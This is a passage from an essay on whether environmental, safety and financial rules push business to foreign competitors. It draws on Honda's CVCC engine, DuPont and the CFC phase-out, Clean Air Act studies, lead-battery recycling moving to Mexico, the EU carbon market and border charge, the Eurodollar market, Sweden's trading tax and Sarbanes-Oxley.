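The emission limits eventually took effect. In 1970 Iacocca had warned that the Clean Air bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles", according to the Cry Wolf Project. In Nixon's office, Ford said his company could probably meet the 1975 limits with some help on the test procedures, but that the 1976 limits were impossible. Carmakers around the world were saying such limits would be almost impossible to meet, according to *Introducing the CVCC*, Honda's own account of the engine it built to meet them.

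It was hard for engineers to reduce all three pollutants at once, because an engine that burns hot enough to use up its hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide also produces more nitrogen oxides. Most companies planned to clean the exhaust afterwards with a catalytic converter. Honda, a small carmaker that needed some advantage over Toyota and Nissan, decided to change how the fuel burned.

*Honda Motor Company's CVCC Engine* (Abernathy and Ronan, 1980) explains how the engine worked. Each cylinder had a small extra chamber around the spark plug. The carburettor fed this chamber a rich mixture, about four parts air to one part fuel, and fed the main cylinder a lean one, about twenty to one. The rich mixture caught fire easily and lit the lean mixture, which burned slowly. The temperature never rose high enough to produce much nitrogen oxide, and the slow burn left time to burn the rest of the fuel.

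Honda sent three prototypes to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which tested them in December 1972. The results are in grams per mile:

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with no controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| US limit for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| US limit due in 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Honda prototypes, low mileage | 0.21 | 1.96 | 0.81 |
| Honda prototype, high mileage | 0.26 | 2.57 | 0.98 |

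Ford replied that the engine would suit only light cars, and specialists at Ford and GM claimed that it used 25% more fuel and lost 25% of its power. Honda then fitted its cylinder heads to the V8 engine of a large Chevrolet Impala, which met the 1975 limits and used slightly less fuel than before. Ford was right to doubt that the engine could meet the 1976 nitrogen oxide limit of 0.4 grams per mile, as the prototypes emitted at least twice that. By July 1973 Ford and Chrysler had signed licences for the technology.

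Three prototypes could not show that an entire industry could comply by 1975. At the EPA's hearings, nobody seriously argued that companies could replace the conventional engine in time, and every carmaker said catalytic converters weren't ready. In April 1973 Ruckelshaus gave them another year. He set looser limits for most of the country, but in California, about a tenth of the market, he set limits strict enough to require converters so that companies would learn to make them. Iacocca had asked Nixon for a similar approach to safety rules, with three years to phase in each change across Ford's range. Phasing in a rule this way can remove much of the cost a company complains about while keeping the rule.

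In testimony that the Cry Wolf Project quotes, GM had warned that putting converters on all its 1975 models might cause "complete stoppage" of production. Under the looser limits, GM still fitted them to nearly all its 1975 cars, and production continued.

Japanese carmakers faced limits at home that were as strict as the American ones or stricter, so they had more reason than American carmakers to complain of laxer rules abroad. After smog made schoolchildren ill in Tokyo in 1970, the Japanese government largely copied the American law. Its limits for 1975 were 0.25 grams of hydrocarbons and 2.1 grams of carbon monoxide per kilometre, which are the American figures converted from miles. (Abernathy and Ronan list them as grams per mile, which makes them look much stricter than they were.) Japan's limit on nitrogen oxides was tighter than the American one. Japanese companies objected too,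 and won a two-year delay to the next cut, but in 1978 Japan began to enforce roughly the nitrogen oxide limit that Congress had set for 1976. By then Congress had postponed that limit several times and relaxed it.

### Why Japanese cars gained ground

Fuel economy fits the timing best. Petrol prices jumped in 1973–74 and again in 1979, and each time Americans turned to small cars, which Japanese companies already built and American companies mostly didn't. Price mattered too. Two years before the first oil shock, Iacocca told Nixon that Toyota and Datsun were undercutting the Pinto by $100. Japanese cars also earned a reputation for breaking down less often. It's hard to say how much each factor contributed, because the same cars were cheap, economical and reliable.

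Regulation probably helped Japanese carmakers a little. The emission limits were the same for cars of every size, and small engines can meet them more easily. Iacocca admitted as much to Nixon, and added that Ford would "just have to be competitive and make smaller cars". The limits also helped Honda. From 1974 to 1977 the EPA rated the Civic with the new engine as the most fuel-efficient of the roughly 300 cars it tested, and by 1977 only three other importers sold more cars in the United States than Honda. But Toyota and Nissan were much bigger, and they didn't owe their success to Honda's engine.

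So the American rules moved some business to Honda, a foreign company, because it complied better than its rivals. It would be odd to protect Ford by removing the reward for making a cleaner car. The emission rules were at most a minor cause of Detroit's decline.

### CFCs and the cost of acting alone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the gas in most spray cans and the coolant in most refrigerators. Manufacturers also used them to make foam and clean circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. DuPont, an American company with nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity, promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. Meanwhile, it warned against acting too soon.

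A DuPont spokesman said in 1975 that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997). Like Arthur D. Little's figures for PVC, these totals covered everything that depended on the chemical.

In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans, and most European governments declined to follow. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American producers lost 20% of the world market as a result, while ICI in Britain and Atochem in France went on supplying spray-can makers. American producers therefore had good evidence for their complaint that a ban by the United States alone favoured the Europeans.

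The American share fell mainly because Americans bought less of the product, so the 20% doesn't mean that Europeans took over the American producers' customers. CFCs were cheap but expensive to transport, so companies made them close to where they sold them, and the ban also applied to imported sprays. Some of those sales would have been lost even without a ban, because Johnson Wax and other big brands had begun to abandon CFCs in 1975, when shoppers became worried. Still, the loss left American producers with too many factories, and for more than a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation.

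The ban also did little to protect the ozone layer in the long run. By 1986, growing use in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had brought world production back to its mid-1970s level. The American ban hadn't caused this growth, so it wasn't strictly leakage, but the growth meant a second American ban would achieve little if other countries kept increasing their output.

In 1980 the EPA proposed to limit the other uses of CFCs. DuPont helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby group of producers and users, to oppose this. The pressure to regulate soon faded, because new studies predicted a smaller loss of ozone and the Reagan administration wasn't keen on regulation. DuPont stopped paying for research into substitutes. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

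In September 1986 the Alliance announced its support for an international limit, and DuPont followed. In its statement, DuPont cited "significant trade and economic equity questions" and said only joint action by governments would work. It thought companies could have substitutes on the market in about five years, given the right incentives.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. From 1990 members had to ban imports of CFCs from countries that hadn't joined, and later imports of products containing them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out to attract CFC factories would have had few places to sell their output. Poorer countries got more time to comply and, from 1990, money to help them do it. Governments have tried to solve the same problem in banking with the Basel rules on capital, and in industries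 such as steel with carbon border charges on imports.

#### What the phase-out cost

DuPont's $8 billion was not a forecast of what a phase-out would cost, so it can't be compared with actual spending, as was possible for vinyl chloride. Producers expected the substitutes to cost five to ten times as much as the most common CFCs, but the chemical was a tiny part of the price of most products that contained it. If a refrigerator holds $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price adds $18.

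Maxwell and Briscoe found that the price of substitutes was not a major obstacle. Redesigning compressors and other equipment cost companies more, but they could manage it if they had time. Many electronics companies started cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or changed how they made the boards so that they didn't need cleaning, rather than wait for DuPont's replacement. Demand for CFCs fell faster than DuPont had expected. In 1990 governments agreed to end production entirely by 2000, and the United States later moved its own deadline up to the end of 1995.

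### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont said it was following the science. Glas, who headed the division that sold CFCs, makes this case in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*. In 1986 two of the company's scientists modelled continued growth in production and found a significant loss of ozone in almost every scenario. In March 1988 an international panel that included one of the two reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

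DuPont also cared a great deal about whether the United States would regulate alone, so the science can't be the whole explanation. In 1987 it told Congress that there was no immediate crisis "that demands unilateral regulation", according to Greenpeace's hostile case study *Du Pont*.

Many others suspected at the time that DuPont wanted to sell the substitutes, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005). DuPont's main CFCs made little profit by the 1980s. The replacements would sell at much higher prices, and few companies knew how to make them. But customers wouldn't pay more while ordinary CFCs were legal, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. Falkner notes that the company had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s. Dialogue Earth quotes the head of DuPont's Freon division talking in 1988 of "a billion-pound market".

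DuPont dropped the research in the early 1980s and revived it only in 1986, which would be odd if this was a long-laid plan. The profits were also less certain than they looked. Electronics companies left the market, and Congress taxed the windfall that producers would have made as CFCs became scarce and set limits on some of the substitutes. But DuPont may not have foreseen any of that in 1986, so these later events are weak evidence about its motives.

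A third explanation is that DuPont feared being regulated alone again. One of its managers and the director of the Alliance believed that strict American limits were coming unless industry acted. After what happened with spray cans, they had good reason to prefer a treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's support depended partly on assurances from American officials that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage.

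This best explains why DuPont wanted an international rule, although a company with substitutes to sell would also prefer a world market to an American one. All three explanations probably played a part. The science made some regulation probable, and DuPont would lose less, and perhaps gain a good deal, if the regulation covered everyone.

### Would the company accept a rule that binds its rivals?

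DuPont's behaviour suggests a test for other companies. A company that is really worried about foreign advantage should accept a safety rule once it binds foreign rivals too. If it still objects, it has another reason, most often the cost.

DuPont passes this check because it backed the Montreal Protocol, which also bound its foreign rivals, and then went further than the treaty required. Ford does badly because the rules it complained about in 1971 already applied to Toyota. Atochem opposed the Montreal Protocol until the end of the negotiations, so it can't have been objecting only to rules that exempted its rivals.

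A company that fails the test may still be right about the rule. Iacocca also told Nixon that a $50 bumper would save its owner only $13 a year. That argument is about value for money, and it applies to a Toyota as much as to a Ford. It wasn't a very good argument, because on those figures the bumper would pay for itself in about four years. The wage gap was also a real disadvantage, even though Japanese companies had to follow the same rules. Failing the test shows only that an exemption for foreigners isn't the main problem and that the company should make a different argument.

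Passing this test is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company may support a rule that binds everyone if it hurts rivals more. The large chemical companies could afford to develop substitutes, while small producers, especially in developing countries, mostly couldn't. The Montreal Protocol was still worth having, but when the biggest company in an industry supports a rule, legislators should check whether the rule's details shut out smaller competitors for no good reason.

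The test is most misleading when a company supports a treaty it doesn't expect to happen. In 1986 nobody could be sure the ozone talks would succeed, and European producers would accept only a limit that left room for growth. DuPont asked that any further American regulation be consistent with international agreements. If the talks had taken ten years, that request could have delayed American limits for as long. DuPont also wanted 20 to 30 years to phase out CFCs when the EPA wanted ten, and it preferred a weakened treaty to a stricter American law. An observer in 1986 would have struggled to tell whether DuPont was stalling.

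Evidence that DuPont wasn't stalling came later, when it spent over $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and promised to leave the CFC business. Legislators usually have to decide before they can see such evidence, but they can ask whether a company would support a domestic law that takes effect on a fixed date unless a treaty replaces it first. A company has little to lose by agreeing if it expects a treaty soon, but a lot to lose if it is counting on the talks to fail. Legislators could ask the same question of AI executives who call for an agreement with China.

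## Checking whether production moves abroad: evidence from manufacturing

The third link in a competitiveness claim is that business or technical leadership passes to foreign rivals. Business may stay where it is even when a safety rule is expensive and those rivals escape it completely. Economists have tested this link on factories for decades, mostly by studying pollution rules.

The pollution haven hypothesis predicts that if one country makes its factories spend more on controlling pollution than other countries do, dirty production will gradually move to the others. The size of these costs gives some reason to doubt this. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, a review of the research (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017), reports that American manufacturers spent about 0.4% of their turnover on complying with environmental rules in 2005, while paper mills, steelworks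 and oil refineries spent about 1%. A steelmaker that moved abroad to save 1% could easily lose more than that on shipping, and it would have to abandon furnaces it had already paid for.

### Separating the rule from everything else

As with the egg farms, a count of closures can't by itself show whether a rule caused them. American steelworks that shut after Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1970 also faced oil shocks, foreign competition and industry's move from the Midwest to the South. Researchers need to compare them with plants that faced the same pressures but not the rule.

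The Clean Air Act happened to put similar plants under different rules depending on their county. The EPA set national limits for four common pollutants, and each county either met or exceeded each limit. In a county that exceeded a limit, a plant emitting that pollutant had to install the most advanced control equipment whenever it made a large investment, and the state also had to limit emissions from existing plants. Similar plants in counties that met the limit faced much looser rules. Plants that didn't emit the pollutant were exempt in both kinds of county.

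*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone, 2002) used this patchwork to analyse 1.75 million plant records from 1967 to 1987. Comparing a steelworks in a failing county with one in a county that met the limits removes the effects of anything that hit the whole steel industry, such as an oil shock, but not the effects of local downturns. Pittsburgh's county failed all four limits during the recession of 1980–82, so its steelworks might have shrunk because the local economy was weak. Greenstone allowed for this by also looking at Pittsburgh's non-polluting factories, which went through the same recession but didn't face the rules.

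He estimated that between 1972 and 1987 polluting industries lost about 590,000 jobs in the failing counties relative to the passing ones, equal to 3.4% of all American manufacturing jobs. The estimate is rough, and its margin of error puts the loss between 118,000 and just over a million jobs.

This figure compares job changes in failing and passing counties, so it can't be read as the number of jobs the United States lost because of the Clean Air Act. If a plant with 100 workers moves from a failing county to a passing one, the first county loses 100 jobs and the second gains 100. The comparison counts the move twice and shows a relative loss of 200 jobs, even though the country lost none.

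Greenstone could not tell how much of the lost activity went to other counties and how much went abroad. He doubted that it had all stayed in the country, because heavy plants are expensive to move and a county that passes one year may fail a few years later. His comparison also misses the effect of the rules that passing counties did have to follow. He also noted that most workers who lose a job eventually find another, so the cost to the economy is the disruption, which can include a large and lasting pay cut.

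Cropper, Hu and colleagues (2025) have since rechecked the result in *Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy*, using the EPA's official designations. Greenstone had inferred each county's status from its pollution monitors, but until 1978 the EPA judged whole regions of several counties. The researchers found almost no sign that the 1972 designations affected jobs. The 1978 designations reduced employment in the failing counties by roughly 500,000 jobs relative to the others over the following decade. That total is close to Greenstone's, so the relative loss is probably real, but it came later than he thought and they trace it to different pollutants. Congress had toughened the rules for new plants in 1977, just before the EPA switched to judging single counties, and the researchers couldn't tell which change mattered more.

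### How much went abroad

In *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, Hanna (2010) tested whether some of the production left the country. She matched confidential government records of American multinationals' foreign holdings from 1966 to 1999 with the locations of their American plants, to see whether companies expanded abroad after more of those plants came under the strict rules. Regulated companies increased their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%.

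The shift looks much smaller relative to what these companies owned at home, as Hanna's working paper, *U.S. Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2006), puts the extra foreign investment at about 0.6% of their domestic assets in polluting industries. Most of it came from large companies, which seem to have expanded foreign plants they already had, since the rules didn't lead them to invest in more countries. The companies also didn't favour poor countries over rich ones, although the pollution haven hypothesis suggests they would. A rule that applied equally across the United States would probably have a larger effect than Hanna measured, because some companies could escape the Clean Air Act by moving to another county.

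### Batteries

Car battery recycling is the clearest case of a safety rule moving production abroad. In January 2009 the United States cut its limit on lead in outdoor air from 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre to 0.15, while Mexico kept its limit at 1.5. The new US limit mainly affected battery recyclers, which melt down old batteries for the lead.

Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, traced what happened on both sides of the border. Lead in the air near the affected American plants fell by 44% relative to sites that had already met the new limit. American exports of used batteries to Mexico had been roughly flat since 2005, but began to climb within months and quadrupled by the end of 2014. Battery recyclers in Mexico increased their value added by 243% between 2008 and 2013, while similar metal industries there shrank slightly.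 In the previous five years, the recyclers had grown a little more slowly than those industries. Of the 15 American plants operating in 2007, ten were still running at the end of 2014.

Nobody was systematically measuring lead in the air around the Mexican plants, so the three economists studied birthweight instead. They compared babies whose mothers lived within two miles of a plant with babies whose mothers lived two to four miles away. The share weighing under 2.5 kilograms, which had been 9.5%, rose by 2 percentage points in the closer group relative to the other. In hospitals run by the health ministry, which mainly serve poor families, it rose by 4.8 points from 12.8%. They found no clear effect among mothers who used other hospitals. These effects are large compared with most research on pollution and birthweight, but few other studies cover people living so close to such a heavy source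 of lead.

EcoAméricas reported in 2013 that a study by the three North American governments' environmental commission put the increase in battery exports at 449–525% between 2004 and 2011, but did not directly link it to standards. That caution was reasonable, because a big American company had built a recycling plant in Mexico in 2004, which could also have raised exports. Tanaka and colleagues have a much stronger case for the link, because battery exports departed from their earlier trend in mid-2009, just after the limit changed, and grew faster than exports of other metal products.

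So the recyclers could truthfully have said that the rule would send work to Mexico. It's much harder to argue that the United States suffered a lasting national loss, since the industry had only 15 plants. The more serious objection is that Mexican children bore some of the harm that the rule prevented in the United States, a problem known as leakage. The United States could have reduced that harm without giving up its limit by restricting exports of used batteries, and Mexico could have reduced it by tightening its own rules sooner. The three economists note in VoxEU that Mexico did tighten them in 2015.

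### Why most studies find little

In 2020 the World Bank wrote that cheaper trade and stricter rules could have driven polluters to poor countries, but that "this has not happened". That is roughly true of manufacturing in general, though the battery case is an exception.

Dechezleprêtre and Sato found broad support for the view that countries import more dirty goods when they tighten environmental rules, but the effects were small and concentrated in a few industries. In one of the studies they reviewed, Aldy and Pizer estimated from past changes in American energy prices that a carbon price of $15 a tonne would raise net imports of energy-intensive goods such as steel and cement by 0.1–0.8%. Sato and Dechezleprêtre's own study of 42 countries found that differences in energy prices explained about 0.01% of the variation in trade. Wages, skills, raw materials and distance matter far more.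 The findings on foreign investment are more mixed and vary considerably with the data and method.

Studies of jobs reach similar results. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih attributed at most 2% of the fall in employment in the industries they studied between 1984 and 1994 to environmental rules. Berman and Bui compared oil refineries in Los Angeles, which faced some of the strictest air rules in the country, with refineries elsewhere. Their estimates of the effect over 12 years ranged from a loss of fewer than 3,500 jobs to a gain of 11,700. A gain is possible partly because pollution controls need workers to operate them.

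An average across all industries can hide a large effect in one of them. Ederington, Levinson and Minier found that the effect of regulation on trade was hard to detect in industries with expensive plants, and argued that averages understate it for "footloose" industries, which can move easily. Fifteen battery recyclers would barely affect the average in a study of all manufacturing. Anyone judging an industry's warning should therefore start with the average, then look for evidence on that industry.

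### Can a rule make companies more competitive?

The economists Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that strict rules can help the companies they bind. Their argument, now called the Porter hypothesis, is that a rule prompts companies to invent cleaner processes, and the savings may exceed the cost of complying. A country that regulates early may also give its companies a head start in selling clean technology to other countries. Safety measures can save raw material, as Goodrich's steam column did by recovering vinyl chloride that had previously escaped, and they can win customers, as Honda's engine did.

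Companies might sometimes need a law to make them save money, even though they already have a reason to do it. If the first company to try a new process bears the cost of learning how to use it and its rivals can then copy the result, each has a reason to wait for another to go first. A rule that makes them all switch ends the waiting.

The evidence supports the first half of Porter's argument better than the second. Rules do encourage clean invention. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre found that the EU's carbon market raised low-carbon patenting by up to 10% among the companies it covered. But Dechezleprêtre and Sato concluded that the benefits of such innovation don't appear to outweigh the costs for the regulated companies. Some of the gains may go to others, such as filter makers, and the rule may be well worth having for people's health, but legislators shouldn't promise an industry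 that a rule will pay for itself.

### Europe's carbon market

Since 2005 the EU has required power stations and large factories to hand over a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Companies can buy and sell the permits, so emissions have a price. The market covers about 12,000 installations. When it opened, most of their foreign competitors paid nothing for carbon. Leakage would be especially damaging here because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever a factory releases it.

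Researchers have looked for leakage and mostly not found it. Branger, Quirion and Chevallier checked whether the EU imported more steel and cement when carbon permits became more expensive between 2004 and 2012, and found little evidence that it did. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, looked at trade across manufacturing, including the carbon emitted in making the goods, and found no evidence of leakage. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, studied where multinationals emitted carbon. These companies ought to find it easiest to shift production because they already have plants in other countries, but the researchers found no sign that the carbon market had made them do so.

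These results are reassuring about a low carbon price. Permits usually cost less than €10 a tonne between 2012 and 2017, but about €80 in 2022 and 2023, a price that factories might no longer be able to ignore. Companies were also getting many of their permits free, to stop them from leaving. The studies therefore can't show what would have happened if companies had paid for every tonne.

#### Free permits

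A free permit reduces a company's bill without removing its reason to pollute less. A factory that emits 100 tonnes when permits cost €50 a tonne pays €5,000 if it has to buy them all, and €500 if it gets 90 free. In either case, cutting its emissions by ten tonnes saves it €500. The factory loses its free permits if it closes, so it also has a reason to stay open.

Giving permits away costs governments the money they could have raised by auctioning them. The EU was supposed to reserve free permits for industries at risk of leakage. Under its 2009 rules, an industry could qualify if its extra carbon costs were high or if it traded heavily with the rest of the world. By the end of that year, 60% of industrial sectors, accounting for 95% of emissions, had qualified, according to CE Delft (2021), a Dutch consultancy. The test therefore did little to identify the industries that might move abroad.

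In 2014, the economists Ralf Martin, Mirabelle Muûls, Laure de Preux and Ulrich Wagner reasoned that a permit should be given away free only if it makes a company less likely to move, so a company that would stay anyway should get none. By that standard, the EU was greatly overcompensating industry for the risk of leakage. They calculated that distributing the same number of permits differently would have cut the risk of job losses by more than half.

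In a related paper, they drew on interviews with almost 400 managers at regulated companies. Companies with high emissions for their size were more likely to consider moving or cutting production, but overall trade exposure made little difference. Yet most of the industries that got free permits had qualified because of trade. Managers also had a reason to exaggerate the risk, so it may have been lower than they reported.

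Governments can also pay companies to change their plants. The European Commission's *Climate Action Progress Report 2026* describes a proposed Industrial Decarbonisation Bank that would mobilise €100 billion for investment in clean technology. The bank would at least tie the money to something the public wants, though some of it would probably go to companies that would have invested anyway.

#### The border charge

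The EU is now replacing free permits with a charge on imports, the carbon border adjustment mechanism. Like the permits, the charge is meant to protect European producers from competitors with lower carbon costs, as Neder explains in *A guide to the EU CBAM* (2026). It covers goods such as steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser. At first, importers only had to report the emissions from making these goods, but since January 2026 they have also owed money for those emissions.

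An importer must buy a certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide, at a price that follows that of EU permits. If a foreign mill emits two tonnes in making a tonne of steel and permits cost €70, the full charge is €140. If the mill has already paid €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home, the importer deducts €40 and owes €100. The charge in effect extends a process rule to foreign producers, at least for what they sell in Europe.

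The deduction for carbon costs paid abroad gives other governments a reason to price carbon themselves, because they can then keep money that would otherwise go to the EU. The Commission has set detailed rules for the deduction, which explicitly recognise Turkey's carbon market, as Haas reported in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (2026). If more countries price carbon, fewer rivals will escape the cost. The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members put similar pressure on countries to join.

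It's too early to say whether the charge prevents leakage, because no importer has paid it yet. Certificates for goods imported in 2026 go on sale on 1 February 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). The first bills will also be small, because the EU reduces the charge to match the free permits its own producers still receive. A 2023 EU law let producers keep 97.5% of those permits in 2026 and phased them out by 2034.

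The latest emissions figures also don't show whether production is moving abroad. Silva (2026), in *EU industrial emissions fall as Commission outlines proposed CBAM extension*, reported that industrial emissions in the carbon market fell by 3.3% in 2025. That was the year before the charge took effect, and emissions fall both when a plant becomes cleaner and when it closes and its customers buy from abroad.

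The charge has two gaps that REACH also has. A company can avoid the charge on foreign steel by importing products made from it. The Commission has proposed covering another 180 steel and aluminium products to make this harder. The charge also doesn't protect European steelmakers' sales abroad. On 1 December 2026 the European Parliament and EU governments provisionally agreed to strengthen the mechanism, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026).

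### Which industries move

A company gains by moving abroad only if the rule adds more to its costs than producing abroad and shipping the goods back would. If a rule adds $10 to the cost of a tonne of metal, the company has a reason to move if making the metal abroad and shipping it home would add $8, but not if it would add $15. Predicting whether production will move therefore requires knowing the cost of transport as well as the cost of the rule relative to the product's value.

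Making cement emits a lot of carbon relative to what cement sells for, so a carbon price adds a lot to its cost. But cement is also heavy and cheap, so few buyers will pay to haul it far by road. A cement works on the coast, a short voyage from a country with no carbon price, is therefore much more exposed to foreign competition than one far inland. Many industries with high pollution costs are similarly protected, because their plants are expensive to replace or their products are expensive to move.

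Battery recyclers had little protection, since both old batteries and lead are fairly easy to transport. Tanaka and colleagues cite an estimate that meeting the new limit would cost 14 plants a total of $9.6 million a year. The industry produced about a million tonnes of lead a year, so the cost was roughly $9 a tonne, when lead sold for well over $1,000. The estimate may be too low, especially for old plants. But if it's roughly right, a cost of about 1% of the price of lead was enough to move production, presumably because recycling in Mexico was already almost as cheap.

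Whether production moves also depends on whether a suitable place is nearby. American recyclers could legally send used batteries only to Canada or Mexico, and Mexico had the looser limit. Within New York State, companies could escape the Clean Air Act's stricter rules by choosing another county. List and colleagues found that those rules cut the number of plants moving into a county by nearly 63%, a far larger effect than most studies find between countries. Neighbouring counties have similar wages, roads and customers, so a difference in regulation has more influence on where a plant goes.

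The multinationals Hanna studied already had factories abroad that they could expand, so they moved production without having to build new ones. A manufacturer that says it will leave should be able to name the plant that would take over the work and say what it would cost to make the goods there and ship them back.

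## Checking how easily the business can move: banking and securities

A battery recycler that leaves the country needs a furnace somewhere else, but a bank can sometimes escape a rule in less than a day by recording a trade at its London office instead of its New York one. The third link in a competitiveness claim should therefore be most likely to hold in finance, and several times large amounts of business did leave quickly. But a particular business may still be tied down, for example by a court that enforces its contracts or investors who trust a strict regulator. Bank failures are also so expensive that a country can keep the business and end up worse off.

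### How London got the dollar business

After the bank failures of the Great Depression, the US government capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits, so that they wouldn't take reckless risks to outbid each other for savings. The cap, known as Regulation Q, did not apply to banks abroad.

In 1955 Britain's Midland Bank took advantage of that gap, as the St. Louis Fed (2022) describes. Midland offered 1.875% on 30-day dollar deposits, more than American banks could legally pay. It sold the dollars for pounds and arranged to buy the dollars back later at a premium of 2.125%. In effect it had borrowed pounds at 4%, when the Bank of England's official rate was 4.5%.

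Bankers came to use the term "Eurodollars" for dollars deposited outside the United States. The interest attracted depositors, but the banker Walter Wriston notes in his essay *Dumb Networks and Smart Capital* that holding dollars abroad also kept them away from possible seizure. Several countries could have hosted the business, but Schenk's *The Origins of the Eurodollar Market in London* found that London's main advantage was its light regulation of Eurodollars. The Bank of England left the market alone even when it restricted the use of pounds.

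The bond business followed. According to Gore's *The Syndicate, episode three*, the English banker George Bolton visited New York in the autumn of 1962 and learned that the US government had quietly asked the big American banks to stop lending to Europeans. In July 1963 President Kennedy proposed the interest equalization tax, a tax on Americans' purchases of foreign securities. On a long-term bond it was 15% of the price, roughly equivalent to adding one percentage point to the borrower's interest rate. The tax was meant to slow the flow of dollars out of the country, so it wasn't a safety rule, but bankers made the usual prediction that business would move abroad. By one often repeated account, Henry Alexander, the chairman of the New York bank Morgan Guaranty, told colleagues on the day of the proposal that the tax would force the business to London.

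He was right. European companies and governments began selling dollar bonds, called Eurobonds, through banks in London. The tax greatly enlarged a market that was already starting. Bankers had signed the best-known early deal, for the Italian motorway company Autostrade, about two weeks before Kennedy's announcement, so Euromoney's *Eurobond Market* slightly overstates the tax's role when it says the tax created the market.

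Congress let the tax lapse in 1974 and had phased out most of the deposit caps by 1986, but much of the business stayed in London. Traders want to deal where other traders are, so a financial centre can keep its lead long after the reason for it has gone. American aircraft makers likewise kept their lead after the Cold War orders that created it had ended.

The United States lost less than New York did, because American banks opened branches in London and did a large share of the Eurodollar business themselves. Their shareholders kept the profits even though the jobs went to London. The deposit caps also became worse at keeping banks safe, because savers withdrew their money when market interest rates rose above the caps in the 1960s and 1970s. That was a better reason to abolish the caps than the lost business was.

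### Sweden's tax on share trading

In January 1984 Sweden began charging the buyer and the seller in each share trade a tax of 0.5% each, so an investor who bought a share and later sold it paid 1%. The government doubled the rates in July 1986.

Umlauf (1993), in *Transaction taxes and the behavior of the Swedish stock market*, found that 60% of the trading in the 11 most active Swedish shares then moved to London. Those shares made up more than half of all trading in Swedish stocks, so at least 30% of all trading had left Sweden. By 1990 about half had left. Umlauf also found that share prices swung about as much as before, although supporters had hoped the tax would calm speculation.

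In 1989 Sweden taxed bond trades too, at no more than 0.15%. Bond trading fell by about 85% within a week, and trading in bond futures almost stopped. Some of the lost trading didn't go abroad, because traders switched to untaxed loans or traded less. The government abolished the bond tax in 1990 and the share tax at the end of 1991, and much of the trading came back. Swedish companies and most of their investors had stayed in Sweden, which may be why trading returned to Stockholm while the Eurobond business did not return to New York.

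The Swedish tax was unusually easy to avoid because it applied to the services of Swedish brokers. Anyone who traded Volvo shares through a broker in London paid nothing. Britain has long charged a 0.5% stamp duty on purchases of British shares, but the duty applies to registering the new owner, so a buyer in New York who uses an American broker still owes it and can't become the legal owner without paying. The British duty is therefore closer to a product rule, in the terms used for eggs, while the Swedish tax was a process rule.

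*Improving resilience increasing revenue* (2017), a paper by Stamp Out Poverty, which campaigns for such taxes, lists as a myth the claim that Sweden's failure proves they don't work. The group has an obvious interest, but the British duty supports it on this point. France, Italy and Spain have since also tied their taxes to where a company is based. Professional traders can still avoid even the British duty by signing contracts that pay out when a share price moves, without owning the share.

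### Sarbanes-Oxley and foreign listings

In 2002, after accounting frauds brought down the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 404 required companies to test the internal controls that keep their accounts accurate, and to pay an auditor to check the result. The Act also covered foreign companies listed on American exchanges, but a company in Brazil or South Korea could avoid it by listing in London instead.

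Companies had good reason to complain about the cost. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, had expected the section to cost the average company about $91,000 a year, excluding the auditor's fee. A survey of 217 companies by Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, put the average first-year cost at $4.36 million. The survey included auditors' fees and covered mostly large companies, so the two figures aren't comparable, but the SEC's forecast was clearly much too low.

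Two reports then warned that New York was losing its lead. The first came in November 2006 from the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a private group of executives and academics known as the Paulson Committee because the Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, had welcomed its work. The committee found that American markets' share of the money companies raised in initial public offerings outside their home countries had fallen from 50% in 2000 to 5% in 2005. In January 2007 the consulting firm McKinsey, working for New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, and Senator Charles Schumer, warned that the United States could lose $15–30 billion in annual financial revenue and 30,000 to 60,000 jobs by 2011. Both reports blamed lawsuits as well as Sarbanes-Oxley and asked regulators to apply section 404 more lightly.

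The committee's before-and-after figures start at the top of the dot-com boom, when companies everywhere wanted to list in New York. Foreign stock markets had also improved since then. Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2007), in *Has New York Become Less Competitive in Global Markets?*, looked for a better test. Investors usually pay more for foreign companies with a New York listing than for similar companies without one, probably because submitting to American law reassures shareholders that managers won't cheat them. If Sarbanes-Oxley had made a New York listing a bad bargain, this premium should have shrunk after 2002.

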